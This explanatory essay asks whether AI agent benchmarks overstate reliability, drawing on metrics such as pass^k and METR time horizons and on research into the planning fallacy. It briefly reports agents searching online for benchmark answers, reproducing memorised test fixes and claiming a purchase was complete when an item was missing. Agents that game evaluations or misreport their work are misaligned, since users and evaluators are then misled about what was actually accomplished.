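# Do agent benchmarks overstate reliability by leaving out interruptions, side conditions and messy environments?

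## What does an agent benchmark measure, and what does it leave out?

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps, using tools and reacting to what they return. For example, an agent that has to repair a program opens the files, changes the code, runs it, reads the error message and tries again. Companies now use agents to write software, deal with customers and operate websites. Researchers test how well an agent does such work by running it on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking them, and they publish the share of tasks it completed.

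An agent that scores 80% on a benchmark may not complete about 80% of similar jobs at work, because the benchmark's designers prepared the tasks. They usually gave the agent one clearly described job, working tools, an orderly environment and no interruptions. People often picture their own work in much the same way, imagining the main job going to plan and forgetting what will get in its way. This similarity raises the question of whether benchmark scores make agents look more reliable than they are.

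### How a benchmark run works

Take a small office job, adding up a company's third-quarter sales by region. As a benchmark task it would go roughly like this:

1. A designer writes the instruction. The file sales_q3.csv lists every sale from July to September; add up the revenue for each region and save the result as summary.csv in the folder "reports".
2. The testers connect a model to a scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act.
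3. They start the environment, meaning the files, programs or websites on which the agent will work. Here it could be an isolated computer holding the sales file, an empty folder and a program for running code.
4. The agent acts. The model proposes a command, the scaffold carries it out and passes back the output, and the model chooses its next command accordingly. This goes on until the model declares the job finished or hits a limit on time or text.
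5. A grader marks the attempt. Usually this is a program, sometimes a second AI model or a person. For the sales job it would open summary.csv and compare the totals with the correct ones.
6. The testers do the same for every other task, sometimes several times each, and report the average.

Graders mostly check the state of the environment after the agent finishes. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes this outcome from the transcript, the full record of what the agent did and wrote. If an agent writes that it has booked a flight, that claim is part of the transcript, while the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation.

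The resulting score reflects the whole setup, including the model, the scaffold and the computing resources. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a better one on the same set of programming tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of technical work such as building software, Anthropic measured a gap of six percentage points between the setups with the least and the most computing resources.

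Published scores mostly come from clean runs, which have complete instructions, working tools and no interruptions, and often from only a few of them. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), agent benchmarks typically report a single accuracy figure from a single run in a fixed environment.

### Success rate, pass^k and time horizon

The average success rate is the number of successful attempts divided by the total number of attempts. It doesn't show how the failures are spread across tasks. Suppose three agents attempt the same ten tasks many times, and each succeeds in 80% of its attempts. The steady agent always completes eight of the tasks and never completes the other two. The mixed agent always completes five and has a 60% chance of completing each of the rest. The erratic agent has an 80% chance of completing each task.

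Telling them apart requires pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks.

| Agent | Average success | pass^3 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Mixed | 80% | 61% | 51% |
| Erratic | 80% | 51% | 17% |

The erratic agent's last figure is 0.8 to the eighth power. If an office gave this agent the sales summary every quarter, the chance that all eight summaries over two years would be correct is about one in six. With the steady agent, the office would soon learn which two jobs to keep for a human.

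*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which has agents serve simulated customers of a shop or an airline, introduced pass^k. The benchmark runs each task n times, counts the c successes, and divides the number of ways to choose k attempts from the c successes by the number of ways to choose k from all n. With eight successes in ten attempts, 56 of the 120 possible groups of three contain no failure, so the estimate of pass^3 for that task is 47%. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, succeeded in about 61% of attempts on the shop tasks, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. If every task had been equally hard for it, pass^8 would have been around 2%. So GPT-4o was steady on some tasks and erratic on others, like the mixed agent in the table.

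That result is old, but newer models are also inconsistent. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each task. For each task they computed (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate. This score is 1 if the agent always or never succeeds and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The steady agent above would average 1, the mixed one 0.52 and the erratic one 0.36. Consistency was low across all the models, and overall reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of releases. They used just two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, and one of the two did show moderate gains, so the size of the problem elsewhere is uncertain. A single attempt per task cannot reveal inconsistency. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) criticizes SWE-bench and WebArena, two widely used benchmarks for programming and for websites, on these grounds. Their scoring would not distinguish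 between the three agents in the table.

The time horizon expresses ability as a length of task. It is the length, in skilled-human time, that an agent completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, developed it at METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, that take a person anything from a second to 30 hours. They timed skilled professionals on most of them, had agents attempt them about eight times each, and fitted a curve to each agent's results:

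probability of success = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ is the S-shaped logistic curve, which equals one half when t equals h. OpenAI's o3 model had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Progress since then has been fast. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models are quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research and development, and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure.

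A 110-minute horizon does not mean 110 minutes of dependable work, because it is measured at 50% success. In the 2025 data, the horizon at 80% success was four to six times shorter. The 50% figure also doesn't mean that a model has an even chance on every task of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third, and varied on the rest. In a METR note on the 2025 paper's limitations (2026), one of its main authors warns against concluding that people can hand over every task shorter than the horizon, since some work is only worth automating at success rates of 98% or more.

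The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising a time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

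### The same job in an office

In a real company, a manager would probably send a message on Tuesday asking for the regional sales summary in time for Thursday's board meeting. The shared drive holds sales_q3.csv, sales_q3_final.csv and a third version that someone in finance corrected last week and saved under their own name. An old note lists regions that no longer exist. On Wednesday the manager writes again because the board now wants the northern region split in two. While the employee is redoing the totals, a colleague asks for an unrelated invoice. Company rules forbid customers' names in board papers, and last quarter's summary can't be moved because other spreadsheets use its data.

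The focal task is the main job that a person plans or a benchmark scores, considered separately from everything around it. Here the focal task is adding up revenue by region, and the arithmetic is no harder than before.

The manager's second message and the colleague's request are interruptions, which are events during the work that change the agent's instructions, divert it or stop it for a time. In the benchmark version, the instructions don't change after the agent starts, and no one else asks it to do anything.

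The rules about customers' names and last quarter's summary are side conditions, which are requirements beyond the main goal about how the task is done or what must be left alone. An agent that destroyed the old summary would still get full marks from a grader that only checks the totals in summary.csv. Real graders have this weakness too. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent in their shop could break the shop's policy by processing a return without asking the customer to confirm it, and still pass. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) searched the logs of agent runs and found agents paying for flights with the wrong credit card, behaviour that evaluations rarely detect or penalise.

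The competing files and the old note make this a messy environment, meaning a workplace with irrelevant, outdated, scattered or changing material that nobody prepared for the task. The manager doesn't name a file, presumably assuming the employee knows which one finance trusts. METR says most real work draws on earlier conversations, tacit knowledge or familiarity with a project, while its own tasks are self-contained and "cleaner" than paid work. It compares its tasks to jobs for a new hire or a freelance contractor.

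Some benchmarks, such as τ-bench, include some of these complications. Its simulated customers reveal what they want gradually and sometimes add a request partway through, and the agent must follow a policy document. But the designers rewrote each customer's instructions and reran the task until they were certain that only one final database state could be correct.

### Two clean designs

*REAL*, a 2025 benchmark by Garg, Caples and colleagues, uses copies of 11 well-known websites, including Amazon, Gmail and Airbnb, and sets 112 tasks on them. In one task, the agent has to book the last place the user stayed in London, for given dates, and message the landlord. On the live sites, prices and page layouts would change between tests, and a mistaken booking would cost money. On the copies, every price, message and date is fixed. The user is already logged in, and the designers removed the CAPTCHAs,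 the puzzles websites use to block automated visitors. When the agent reports that it has finished, a program compares the site's stored data from before and after the task. If the task requires a written answer, an AI model marks it against a rubric.

REAL's tasks were hard for agents even in a clean environment. The best model in the main comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed 41% of them, while people given three minutes per task completed 96%. Some failures happened without any obstacle. For example, an agent asked to buy two items put one in the basket, missed the button for the other, and went through checkout as if it had both. Testers can also make the environment less clean by switching on delays and error messages, and a few tasks are deliberately impossible, to test whether the agent reports this.

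SWE-bench Verified is a cleaner version of SWE-bench, made by removing flawed tasks. The original SWE-bench took real problem reports from 12 open-source software projects. The agent receives the report and the code as it stood before the repair, and has to write the repair. Hidden tests then check that the fault is gone and that unrelated functions still work, which is a side condition that the score does count. OpenAI suspected that many of the tasks were unfair and had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of them, three to a task. They flagged 38.3% for vague problem descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject a correct solution. OpenAI removed the 68.3% of tasks in which any of its three reviewers saw a serious flaw, and kept 500 of the rest. GPT-4o's score rose from 16% on the original to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified.

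Much of that rise corrected scores that had been unfairly low. One discarded task required the exact wording of a warning message, which the project's developers had agreed on in a discussion the agent could not see. OpenAI also found that scores rose within each band of difficulty, as one would expect if impossible tasks had been removed, but not if the mix had only shifted towards easier ones. Still, real users wrote the vague reports that were filtered out, and real developers resolved them, sometimes by talking them over. Removing them made the test fairer but narrowed the kind of work to which the score applies. Epoch AI, a research group, adds that most of the remaining problems would take an engineer less than an hour, and that results might not carry over to companies' private code.

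The cleaning was incomplete. By February 2026 the top score stood at 80.9%, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would stop reporting results on the benchmark. Its reviewers had audited 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. All the frontier models they probed could also reproduce the original repair or details of the problem text for some tasks, which suggests that the models had been trained on that material. Flawed tests lower scores and memorised answers raise them, so a gap between a benchmark and real work can have causes other than the absence of interruptions or cluttered drives from the test.

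### When a score overstates reliability

In a narrow sense, an agent is reliable if it repeatedly succeeds at the same task under the same conditions. Testers can measure this with pass^k in the prepared environment. In a wider sense, a reliable agent also copes when conditions change, which testers can't establish by repeating the task under the same conditions, however many times they run it.

A benchmark score describes how an agent performed on particular tasks, with a particular scaffold and computer, and without interruptions. It overstates reliability only when someone reads it as a forecast for other conditions in which the agent does worse. Many uses don't involve such a forecast. For example, METR's note puts more weight on how fast time horizons grow than on any particular model's horizon, and that trend can be sound even if every task in the suite is tidier than office work. Benchmark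 designers also have good reasons to keep tasks tidy, such as making results repeatable.

Benchmarks can also make agents look worse than they are, as the original SWE-bench did. Anthropic describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy that got the customer a better result, but failed the task as written.

The size of the overstatement depends on how often real jobs have complications and how much those complications lower the agent's success rate. Let p be the agent's success rate on clean jobs, q its success rate on jobs with a complication, and m the share of real jobs that have one. If the jobs are otherwise alike, the agent's success rate at work is (1 − m)p + mq, so the benchmark figure p is too high by m(p − q). With invented numbers, if p is 80%, q is 50% and m is 60%, the agent will complete 62% of its work, 18 points below its benchmark score. There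 is no overstatement if real jobs never have complications or if the agent handles complicated jobs as well as clean ones, however artificial the benchmark is.

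## Why do people plan as if nothing will get in the way?

People tend to predict that their own work will go better or faster than similar work has in the past, often even when they know how that work went. Psychologists call this error the planning fallacy. In a class that Buehler, Griffin and Ross surveyed for *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), students said they had finished about two thirds of their past projects later than they expected. Many academics likewise take home a full briefcase on Fridays and intend to get through all of it, although they have never finished more than one or two tasks in a weekend.

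Psychologists have good evidence that people predict from their plans. They have weaker evidence that the predictions fail because people forget about interruptions.

### Inside and outside views

Suppose an employee has to say on Tuesday morning when the quarterly sales summary will be ready. They could estimate the time needed to find the file, add up the regions and write the page, which comes to about three hours, and conclude that it should be ready by the evening. This is the inside view, which means predicting from the details of the plan. They could also look up the last eight summaries and find that most were ready two days after the request. Predicting from how similar cases turned out is called the outside view.

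In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) named the planning fallacy and blamed it on the inside view, which means judging a project by its own details rather than by how similar projects turned out. Late materials, a strike or bad weather can each delay a building. Each problem is unlikely, so a planner who considers them one at a time will dismiss them all. But suppose ten unrelated problems could delay a job, each with a 5% chance of happening. The chance of avoiding all ten is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%, so the chance of delay is about 40%. Kahneman and Tversky add that people who do allow a margin usually allow too little, because they start from the original estimate and don't move far enough from it.

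Someone taking the outside view doesn't have to work out what might go wrong, because the completion times of past projects already include delays from strikes, bad weather and problems nobody would have thought to list. But it is hard to find past projects that are similar enough. Knowing a project in detail makes this harder, because it then looks unlike anything that came before.

The 1977 report offered little direct evidence for this. It cited an earlier finding that engineers underestimated how long power station repairs would take, and included the remark that scientists and writers are notorious for missing their own deadlines.

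### What students predicted and what happened

Buehler and colleagues tested the idea in five studies with psychology students. In the first, an interviewer telephoned 37 students who were close to finishing an honours thesis and asked when they would hand it in. On average they predicted 34 days and took 55.5. The interviewer also asked when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could. Those predictions averaged 49 days, and fewer than half the students met them.

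Later studies covered more ordinary work. The last row of the table gives the results for students who received no special instructions.

| Task | Predicted | Actual | Finished by the predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honours thesis | 33.9 days | 55.5 days | 30% |
| Coursework planned for the coming week | 5.8 days | 10.7 days | 37% |
| Other jobs planned for that week, such as cleaning a flat | 5.0 days | 9.2 days | 43% |
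| School project planned for the next two weeks | 6.0 days | 7.1 days | 44% |
| One-hour computer tutorial | 5.5 days | 6.8 days | 29% |

The averages in the first four rows leave out students who still hadn't finished when the researchers stopped checking, so the true overruns were larger. Students who predicted a later date for their thesis generally handed it in later, with a correlation of 0.77. But when predictions were wrong, they were usually too early.

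The students might have named early dates only to make a good impression. To check this, Buehler and colleagues told some of the students predicting when they would finish coursework and household jobs that the study was about the accuracy of their predictions. These students were just as optimistic as the rest. They also seemed to believe their predictions. On average they were 74% sure of finishing their coursework on time, but 37% of them did.

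### What they were thinking about

For the fourth row of the table, the researchers left each student alone with a tape recorder and asked them to say every thought aloud while predicting. Of these thoughts, 71% were plans, such as starting on Tuesday and finishing on Wednesday. Only 3% were about problems that might come up, and 1% were about past problems.

This is the most direct evidence that people predict from a plan in which nothing goes wrong, but it has two weaknesses. First, students who mentioned past experience or possible problems were no more likely to finish on time than those who didn't. Second, the students rarely mentioned their deadlines, yet their predictions correlated strongly with those deadlines (0.87), so they may also have allowed for interruptions without mentioning them.

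The same students then recalled a time when they had finished something late, and a time when a friend had. They attributed their own lateness to causes that were more temporary and more specific to the project than the causes they gave for their friend's. Buehler and colleagues give the example of an academic who gets nothing done one weekend because the in-laws are visiting, and expects to get everything done the next weekend because they will be away. That explanation may be true, but the prediction will still fail if another visitor or errand takes up the time. However, the students chose which failures to describe and may have picked unusual ones.

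Reminding students of their past wasn't enough to correct the error. In the fourth study, 123 students had one or two weeks to complete a computer tutorial that took about an hour, and the computer recorded when they finished. One group first described how close to the deadline they usually finished such assignments. They said about a day before, but still predicted an early finish, and were a day too optimistic on average. Another group also worked out what finish date their usual habits implied and described how that might happen. That group predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0 days.

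The second exercise removed the bias without making individual predictions more accurate. The typical miss was still about two days, because some students now predicted too late while others still predicted too early. Buehler and colleagues also couldn't tell whether the students had learned from their past or whether writing a less hopeful story had influenced them.

### Other people's plans

In the fifth study, 123 new students each predicted when someone from the tutorial study would finish. These observers were too pessimistic, predicting 8.5 days on average. The people doing the task had predicted an average of 5.5 days and took 6.8.

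Some observers saw only the other person's thoughts and plans, with nothing about their past. They still predicted 8.0 days, and 59% of them mentioned a possible obstacle, compared with only 10% of the people who had made the plans. So obstacles aren't hard to think of when the plan is someone else's. Buehler and colleagues suggest that the person doing a task is busy working out how to do it, while an observer is judging whether the plan is believable.

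### Focalism

Focalism means thinking about one future event while neglecting the other events that will surround it. In an example from Wilson and Gilbert (2005), a football fan who imagines winning a big game doesn't think of the deadline at work or the car that needs fixing. That sounds exactly like someone who plans a job and forgets about interruptions.

However, the experiments behind the idea were about happiness. For *Focalism* (2000), Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues asked 88 football fans at two rival universities how happy they would be in the days after a game between their teams. Before answering, about half filled in a diary for a day soon after the game, estimating how many hours they would spend on classes, meals, friends and other activities. These fans expected the result to affect their happiness less over the three days after the game than the others did. In further studies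 that compared forecasts with how fans actually felt, those made after the diary exercise were more accurate.

Wilson and colleagues proposed that the same exercise would improve predictions about tasks, but they did not test this. A student might predict a later finish date for an essay after thinking about other assignments, a busy social life and a visit from parents. The exercise may not work for tasks, because the diary seems to have changed the fans' forecasts by making them expect to think about the game less. But a visit from parents delays an essay by taking up hours, whether or not the student is thinking about it.

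The proposal also differs from Kahneman and Tversky's explanation, which is that people neglect how similar tasks went in the past. In focalism, people neglect what else will happen in the future, so they could correct for it on a task they had never done before by looking at their calendar.

There is some evidence that people do consider other demands on their time when the task is close. Wilson and colleagues cite an experiment by Liberman and Trope in which people estimated how many hours they would spend on various activities. Participants took account of how busy they would be when estimating for the following week, but much less when estimating for a week a year away.

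### Planning backwards

*Backward planning* (Wiese, Buehler and Griffin, 2016) is the closest test of whether thinking about obstacles changes people's predictions. A backward planner starts with the last step before the deadline and works back to the present. Project managers recommend the method because it is supposed to reveal steps and obstacles that people otherwise miss.

In four experiments, people planned a task backwards, forwards or in whatever order they liked, then predicted how long before the deadline they would finish. In three of the experiments, they also answered four questions about obstacles. One was how likely they were to "be delayed by interruptions or distractions from outside events", and the others were about forgotten steps, problems in general and how hard it would be to keep to the plan.

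| Task | Predicted finish before the deadline: backward / forward / any order | Did backward planners expect more obstacles? |
|---|---|---|
| Getting ready for a date (imagined) | 31 / 43 / 45 minutes | Yes |
| Writing a 12-page paper (imagined) | 2.3 / 3.4 / 3.8 days | Yes, but only one question, on keeping to the plan |
| The student's own project | 2.8 / 3.9 / 4.0 days | No |
| An online participant's own project | 2.6 / 4.1 / 3.3 days | No |

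Backward planners predicted a later finish in every experiment, but with real projects they didn't expect more obstacles than other participants. Even in the imagined tasks, the answers about obstacles did not statistically explain the later predictions. Wiese and colleagues pooled all four experiments and report that backward planners expected more obstacles. That result is doubtful because the pooled table gives almost identical figures for the first and last experiments on all six measures, and the obstacle figure for the last experiment doesn't match that experiment's own results. The researchers did not report the question about interruptions separately, so we can't tell whether backward planning made people think of interruptions in particular.

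The last experiment tracked when people finished their projects. On average, those who planned forwards were 1.9 days too optimistic, those who chose their own order 1.2 days, and those who planned backwards 0.2 days. About half of the backward planners' advantage came from finishing earlier than the others, and the rest from predicting a later date. Neither difference was statistically significant on its own among the 125 people who finished, so it's hard to say how much planning backwards improved their predictions.

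### Breaking up the task and imagining the worst

Asking people to list the parts of a task has also had mixed results, according to Wiese and colleagues' review of earlier work. Kruger and Evans found in 2004 that it made predictions more realistic, but others found no effect. It helps less when the parts are few or easy, or when the task is far in the future. A detailed plan can even make people more optimistic. This is understandable if the list covers only the task itself and omits possible interruptions, as when someone splits an essay into reading, drafting and editing but doesn't list a visit from their parents.

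People may think of many obstacles when asked for a worst case but few when asked for a realistic plan. In *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios* (Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues, 2000), students chose an assignment due within three weeks and described how they would complete it in a best case, a worst case or a realistic one. The realistic accounts mentioned 0.5 problems on average, close to the 0.1 in the best cases. The worst cases mentioned almost six, including problems such as a computer crash that destroyed all the data.

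The students who wrote worst cases said that, if things went that way, they would finish about 18 hours after the deadline. The researchers then asked when they really expected to finish, and they answered 1.4 days before the deadline, much like the students who had written best cases. On average, students in all the groups finished almost exactly at the deadline. Although none of them had expected to miss it, 20% did.

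These students had just written down half a dozen obstacles, so they knew about them but had decided they didn't matter. That was partly reasonable, since a story in which everything goes wrong is unlikely, and independent raters also found the worst cases less plausible. But when Newby-Clark and colleagues varied the stories' plausibility in a later experiment, plausible pessimistic stories had no more influence than implausible ones. People did take pessimistic stories into account when making predictions about someone else.

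Other studies have had mixed results on whether thinking about obstacles leads people to predict later finishes. Wiese and colleagues cite one in which it did and two in which it didn't.

### Memory, motivation and strategy

Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie argued in 2005 that people do base predictions on past tasks but misremember how long those tasks took. Someone who recalls a four-hour job as taking three hours will predict three hours next time, even though they are using their experience. *The Effects of Prior Experience on Estimating the Duration of Simple Tasks* supports this with an experiment on anagrams. The more people misjudged how long the previous task had taken, the less accurately they predicted the next one.

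This explanation fits the computer tutorial less well. Those students remembered finishing past assignments about a day before the deadline, so relying on that memory would have made their predictions too late. Bad memory probably matters more for predicting how long a task takes than for predicting the day someone will finish it.

It can also explain overestimates. Roy and Christenfeld reported in 2008 that people tend to overestimate how long short tasks will take, and how long they took, but underestimate long ones. If people simply underestimated all work, they would underestimate short tasks too. However, a task that lasts a few minutes leaves little time for interruptions, so neglecting them could still cause some of the error on longer tasks.

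Another explanation is that people believe what they would like to be true. Brunnermeier and colleagues argue in *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* that expecting an easy task is pleasant, and that this pleasure can outweigh the harm of planning badly. If so, people should become more realistic when they are paid for accuracy and less realistic when they are paid for speed, and Brunnermeier and colleagues report that existing experiments found both effects. MacDonald designed a test of the same prediction for a thesis. People solved two timed rounds of anagrams and then predicted their time for a third. Some were offered money for an accurate prediction and others for finishing fast.

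Outside the laboratory, Buehler, Griffin and MacDonald found in 1997 that people who were owed a tax refund expected to file their taxes earlier than people who weren't, but filed no earlier. Wishful thinking would also explain why the students in Newby-Clark's experiments ignored bad scenarios only when the task was their own. This explanation overlaps with the inside view, because a hopeful person can arrive at an early date by imagining a plan that goes well.

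Planners of large public projects may know that their estimates are too low. The 1957 plan for the Sydney Opera House was to finish by early 1963 for $7 million, but a smaller version opened in 1973 and cost $102 million. A low estimate can help win political approval, and Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies such projects, calls deliberate understatement strategic misrepresentation. Students gain nothing by giving a psychologist too early a date for cleaning their flat, so strategy can't be the whole explanation. But overruns on famous buildings are poor evidence about how people think, because the estimates may have been deliberately low. Flyvbjerg recommends reference class forecasting, which bases estimates on the record of comparable projects and helps correct for optimism whether or not it is deliberate.

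### How much do interruptions explain?

People often predict their working time accurately but still finish late, which is the best reason to suspect interruptions. Something outside the task must take up the extra days. In the last backward-planning experiment, participants predicted that their projects would take 17.4 hours of work. The projects took 17.3 hours, but participants finished about a day later than they had predicted. Reviews cited by Wiese and colleagues also find that people make larger and more frequent errors about when they will finish than about how long they will work.

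People can also finish late without being interrupted, because they put things off. In the tutorial study, students were randomly given one week or two to finish. Students with one week finished after 4.3 days on average, and students with two weeks after 9.1, although the tutorial took about an hour in both cases. Students with the later deadline presumably weren't any busier, so most of the extra five days must have come from choosing to do it later. They had planned for much of that delay, but still finished about 1.2 days later than they predicted, compared with 0.4 days for students with one week.

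In *Finishing on time*, Buehler, Peetz and Griffin (2010) ran four experiments in which they nudged people towards predicting an early or a late finish by giving them a starting point to adjust from. The prediction affected when people finished tasks they did in a single session, but not tasks that needed several. The researchers conclude that a prediction helps people to get started but loses its influence as the work goes on. Interruptions between sessions could be one cause, and fading motivation another.

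Koole and Van't Spijker measured interruptions more directly in *Overcoming the planning fallacy through willpower* (2000). They had some people decide in advance when and where they would do a task. These people made even more optimistic predictions than the others, but they also started sooner, had fewer interruptions and finished closer to the date they had predicted. The drop in interruptions accounted statistically for their smaller error. So interruptions do make people late, but these people made their predictions more accurate by reducing interruptions rather than by allowing more time for them.

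It is well established that people finish many of their own tasks later than they predict, and that they mostly think about their plan when predicting. It is also fairly clear that they give too little weight to how similar tasks went, although using that record corrects the average prediction more than individual ones. The evidence that they specifically overlook interruptions is weaker. People rarely mention obstacles to their own plans, but they can list them when asked, and often keep the same predicted finish date afterwards. Support for focalism would require showing that people predict their tasks better after thinking about the other events in their week, and no experiment described here tested this.

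## Do the people who build and read benchmarks make the same mistake?

Benchmark designers often know what their tests leave out, and some publish a list of the omissions. Readers are more likely to make the planner's mistake, by taking a score from a clean test as a forecast of how an agent will do at work. But the evidence that they do is anecdotal, and some psychological findings suggest the opposite.

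Each explanation of the planning fallacy has a possible counterpart in evaluation:

| Why people's predictions fail | Possible counterpart |
|---|---|
| Attention to the plan | Designers test the focal task and leave out what surrounds it |
| Neglect of past cases | Readers ignore how agents have done in real work |
| Biased memory | Testers drop some failures from the record |
| Wishful thinking | Readers believe the scores they would like to be true |
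| Strategy | Developers pick tests and setups that flatter their models |

### Attention to the plan

Like a student's plan, a benchmark task describes the main job and no obstacles. The cause may be different, because students who planned aloud hardly mentioned problems, whereas METR's designers list what their tasks leave out. In its note on time horizons, METR says that no task involves a back-and-forth with a person. Even Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, which calls the tasks contrived and unrealistic, credits METR with being upfront about this.

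Knowing about the omissions doesn't always prevent the mistake. The students who wrote down half a dozen obstacles still expected to finish before the deadline. METR comes closest to this in a note that extends its trend to predict that agents will reach month-long tasks in about 2030. The same note says that most months-long work requires collaboration, which the test tasks don't include.

Designers might also leave out interruptions they have thought of, because a program has to mark the result. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that automatic marking biases benchmarks towards tasks with clear-cut results. METR's note adds that developers can train models on any automatically marked task, and do so extensively. Models may therefore be better at work that can be marked automatically than at other work. Both effects could make scores too optimistic even if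 designers overlooked nothing.

### Past cases and missing failures

People who commit the planning fallacy usually have a record of late projects they could consult, but readers of benchmarks had much less to consult until recently. Naam, who is highly critical of forecasts based on benchmarks, says the forecasters lacked real-world data, which OpenAI and Google have now begun to publish. Anyone who ignores that data from now on will be closer to committing the planning fallacy.

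A benchmark score is a record of past attempts, so a reader who predicts from it is taking a kind of outside view. But those attempts took place in clean conditions that future attempts won't have. The reader's mistake is choosing poor comparison cases, which is different from imagining a plan and ignoring the record. When METR (2026) announced a larger set of tasks, it wrote that the work had highlighted the importance of defining which distribution of tasks it wants to measure.

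Memory matters less for benchmarks than for people because computers log every run, but testers still decide which failures count. METR restarts runs when its test infrastructure breaks, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) excludes METR runs with fatal errors from most of its reanalysis. Setting these failures aside is a bit like the academic blaming a lost weekend on visiting in-laws. It makes sense if the aim is to measure the model, though a manager waiting for a sales summary would still count a crashed server as a failure.

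METR also drops failures by people, which makes agents look worse. Its human times average only the successful attempts, since people often failed for irrelevant reasons. But if someone gives up after eight hours, the task probably takes longer than that. Counting such attempts would increase the estimated task lengths, and therefore the agents' time horizons.

### Motive and strategy

Developers gain from high scores, so they have a motive to prefer flattering tests, and the choice of scaffold alone can change a score a great deal. But that motive isn't evidence that they leave interruptions and mess out of tests for this reason. Benchmark designers have some reason to want low scores, because a benchmark that every model passes can't measure progress. METR, for example, mostly builds tasks that models can't yet do but might manage in a year or two.

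Inflated scores don't prove that anyone meant to inflate them either. Kapoor and colleagues found two problems that could arise without such intent. Agents searched for the benchmark online instead of solving the task, and leaked data made one scaffold's results invalid, which the researchers discovered after paying for the runs.

Wishful thinking doesn't fully explain the mistake either. According to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), technology optimists cite METR's chart as a sign that machines will soon do most of what skilled people can, while people worried about AI safety cite it as evidence of approaching catastrophe. The second group presumably doesn't want its conclusion to be true.

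### Do readers treat scores as forecasts?

The writer Derek Thompson quotes Sydney Von Arx, a member of METR's staff, as saying that people are "reading too much into the graph" of METR's results in a number of ways. The Star reports that chief executives have radically changed strategy because AI might eventually replace whole departments, although the graph doesn't measure how many jobs AI can replace.

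These anecdotes about prominent readers don't show what success rate an ordinary buyer expects at work after seeing a score of 80%, or whether the buyer has forgotten about interruptions. Researchers could test this by showing people a benchmark score, asking half of them to list what might interrupt the agent in their own office, and then having everyone predict its success rate there. If making the list led to lower and more accurate predictions, that would be good evidence of focalism.

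The answer isn't obvious, because people are optimistic mainly about their own work. Someone reading an agent's score is an observer and might be too pessimistic, like the observers in the tutorial study. A developer judging its own model is more like the student with the plan, and might be too optimistic.

At least one expert reader has guessed too low. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, guessed that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative. But this was a forecast of progress on a benchmark, so it is weak evidence of whether Cotra would overrate an agent in an office.

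### Why designers keep tasks clean

Two runs are comparable only if both agents faced the same job, which is hard to ensure even in a clean test. Kapoor and colleagues found that some companies change a model without notice while keeping its name. *Beyond pass@1* gives every run a fresh copy of its files, so one agent's mistakes can't affect the next run.

A program can mark a total by comparing it with the right answer. It is much harder to write a program that decides whether an agent reacted sensibly when a manager changed the request, because several reactions may be sensible.

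METR usually gives people and agents the same instructions and tools so that the comparison is fair. If a task required knowing about an old conversation with a colleague, the result would partly depend on who had heard it.

Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, just under $2 each. Repeating every run once under each of four kinds of disturbance would bring the total to about $200,000. Writing tasks and timing people on them costs even more per task, and METR describes both as "super expensive" in its note.

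**Safety.** An agent that pays with the wrong credit card does no harm on a copy of an airline's website.

A clean run is also the baseline for measuring the effect of a disturbance. If an agent fails a job after a file goes missing and it is interrupted, testers need its result from a clean run to know whether it could have done the job without those problems.

But most of these reasons support controlled tests, and a controlled test can include disturbances. For example, REAL's optional delays and error messages are as repeatable as the rest of its copied websites. Cost and the difficulty of scoring are better reasons for leaving disturbances out.

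### Time, people and interruptions

The planning fallacy is mostly about how long tasks take, while benchmarks mostly report whether they succeed. A student whose parents come to visit still hands in the essay, but two days late. An agent usually has a limit on its steps or text, and fails if it reaches that limit before finishing. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80. The agent would finish late but get full marks if the limit were 100 operations, and would get no marks if it were 60.

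The human results that benchmarks use for comparison often come from clean conditions too. METR's professionals work on self-contained tasks and try to finish as quickly as possible. A comparison between agents and people can therefore be fair even if neither would do as well in an office, but not if disturbances would hurt one more than the other. METR also thinks its human times are probably too long in one respect, because an employee who knows the project would be faster than an outsider.

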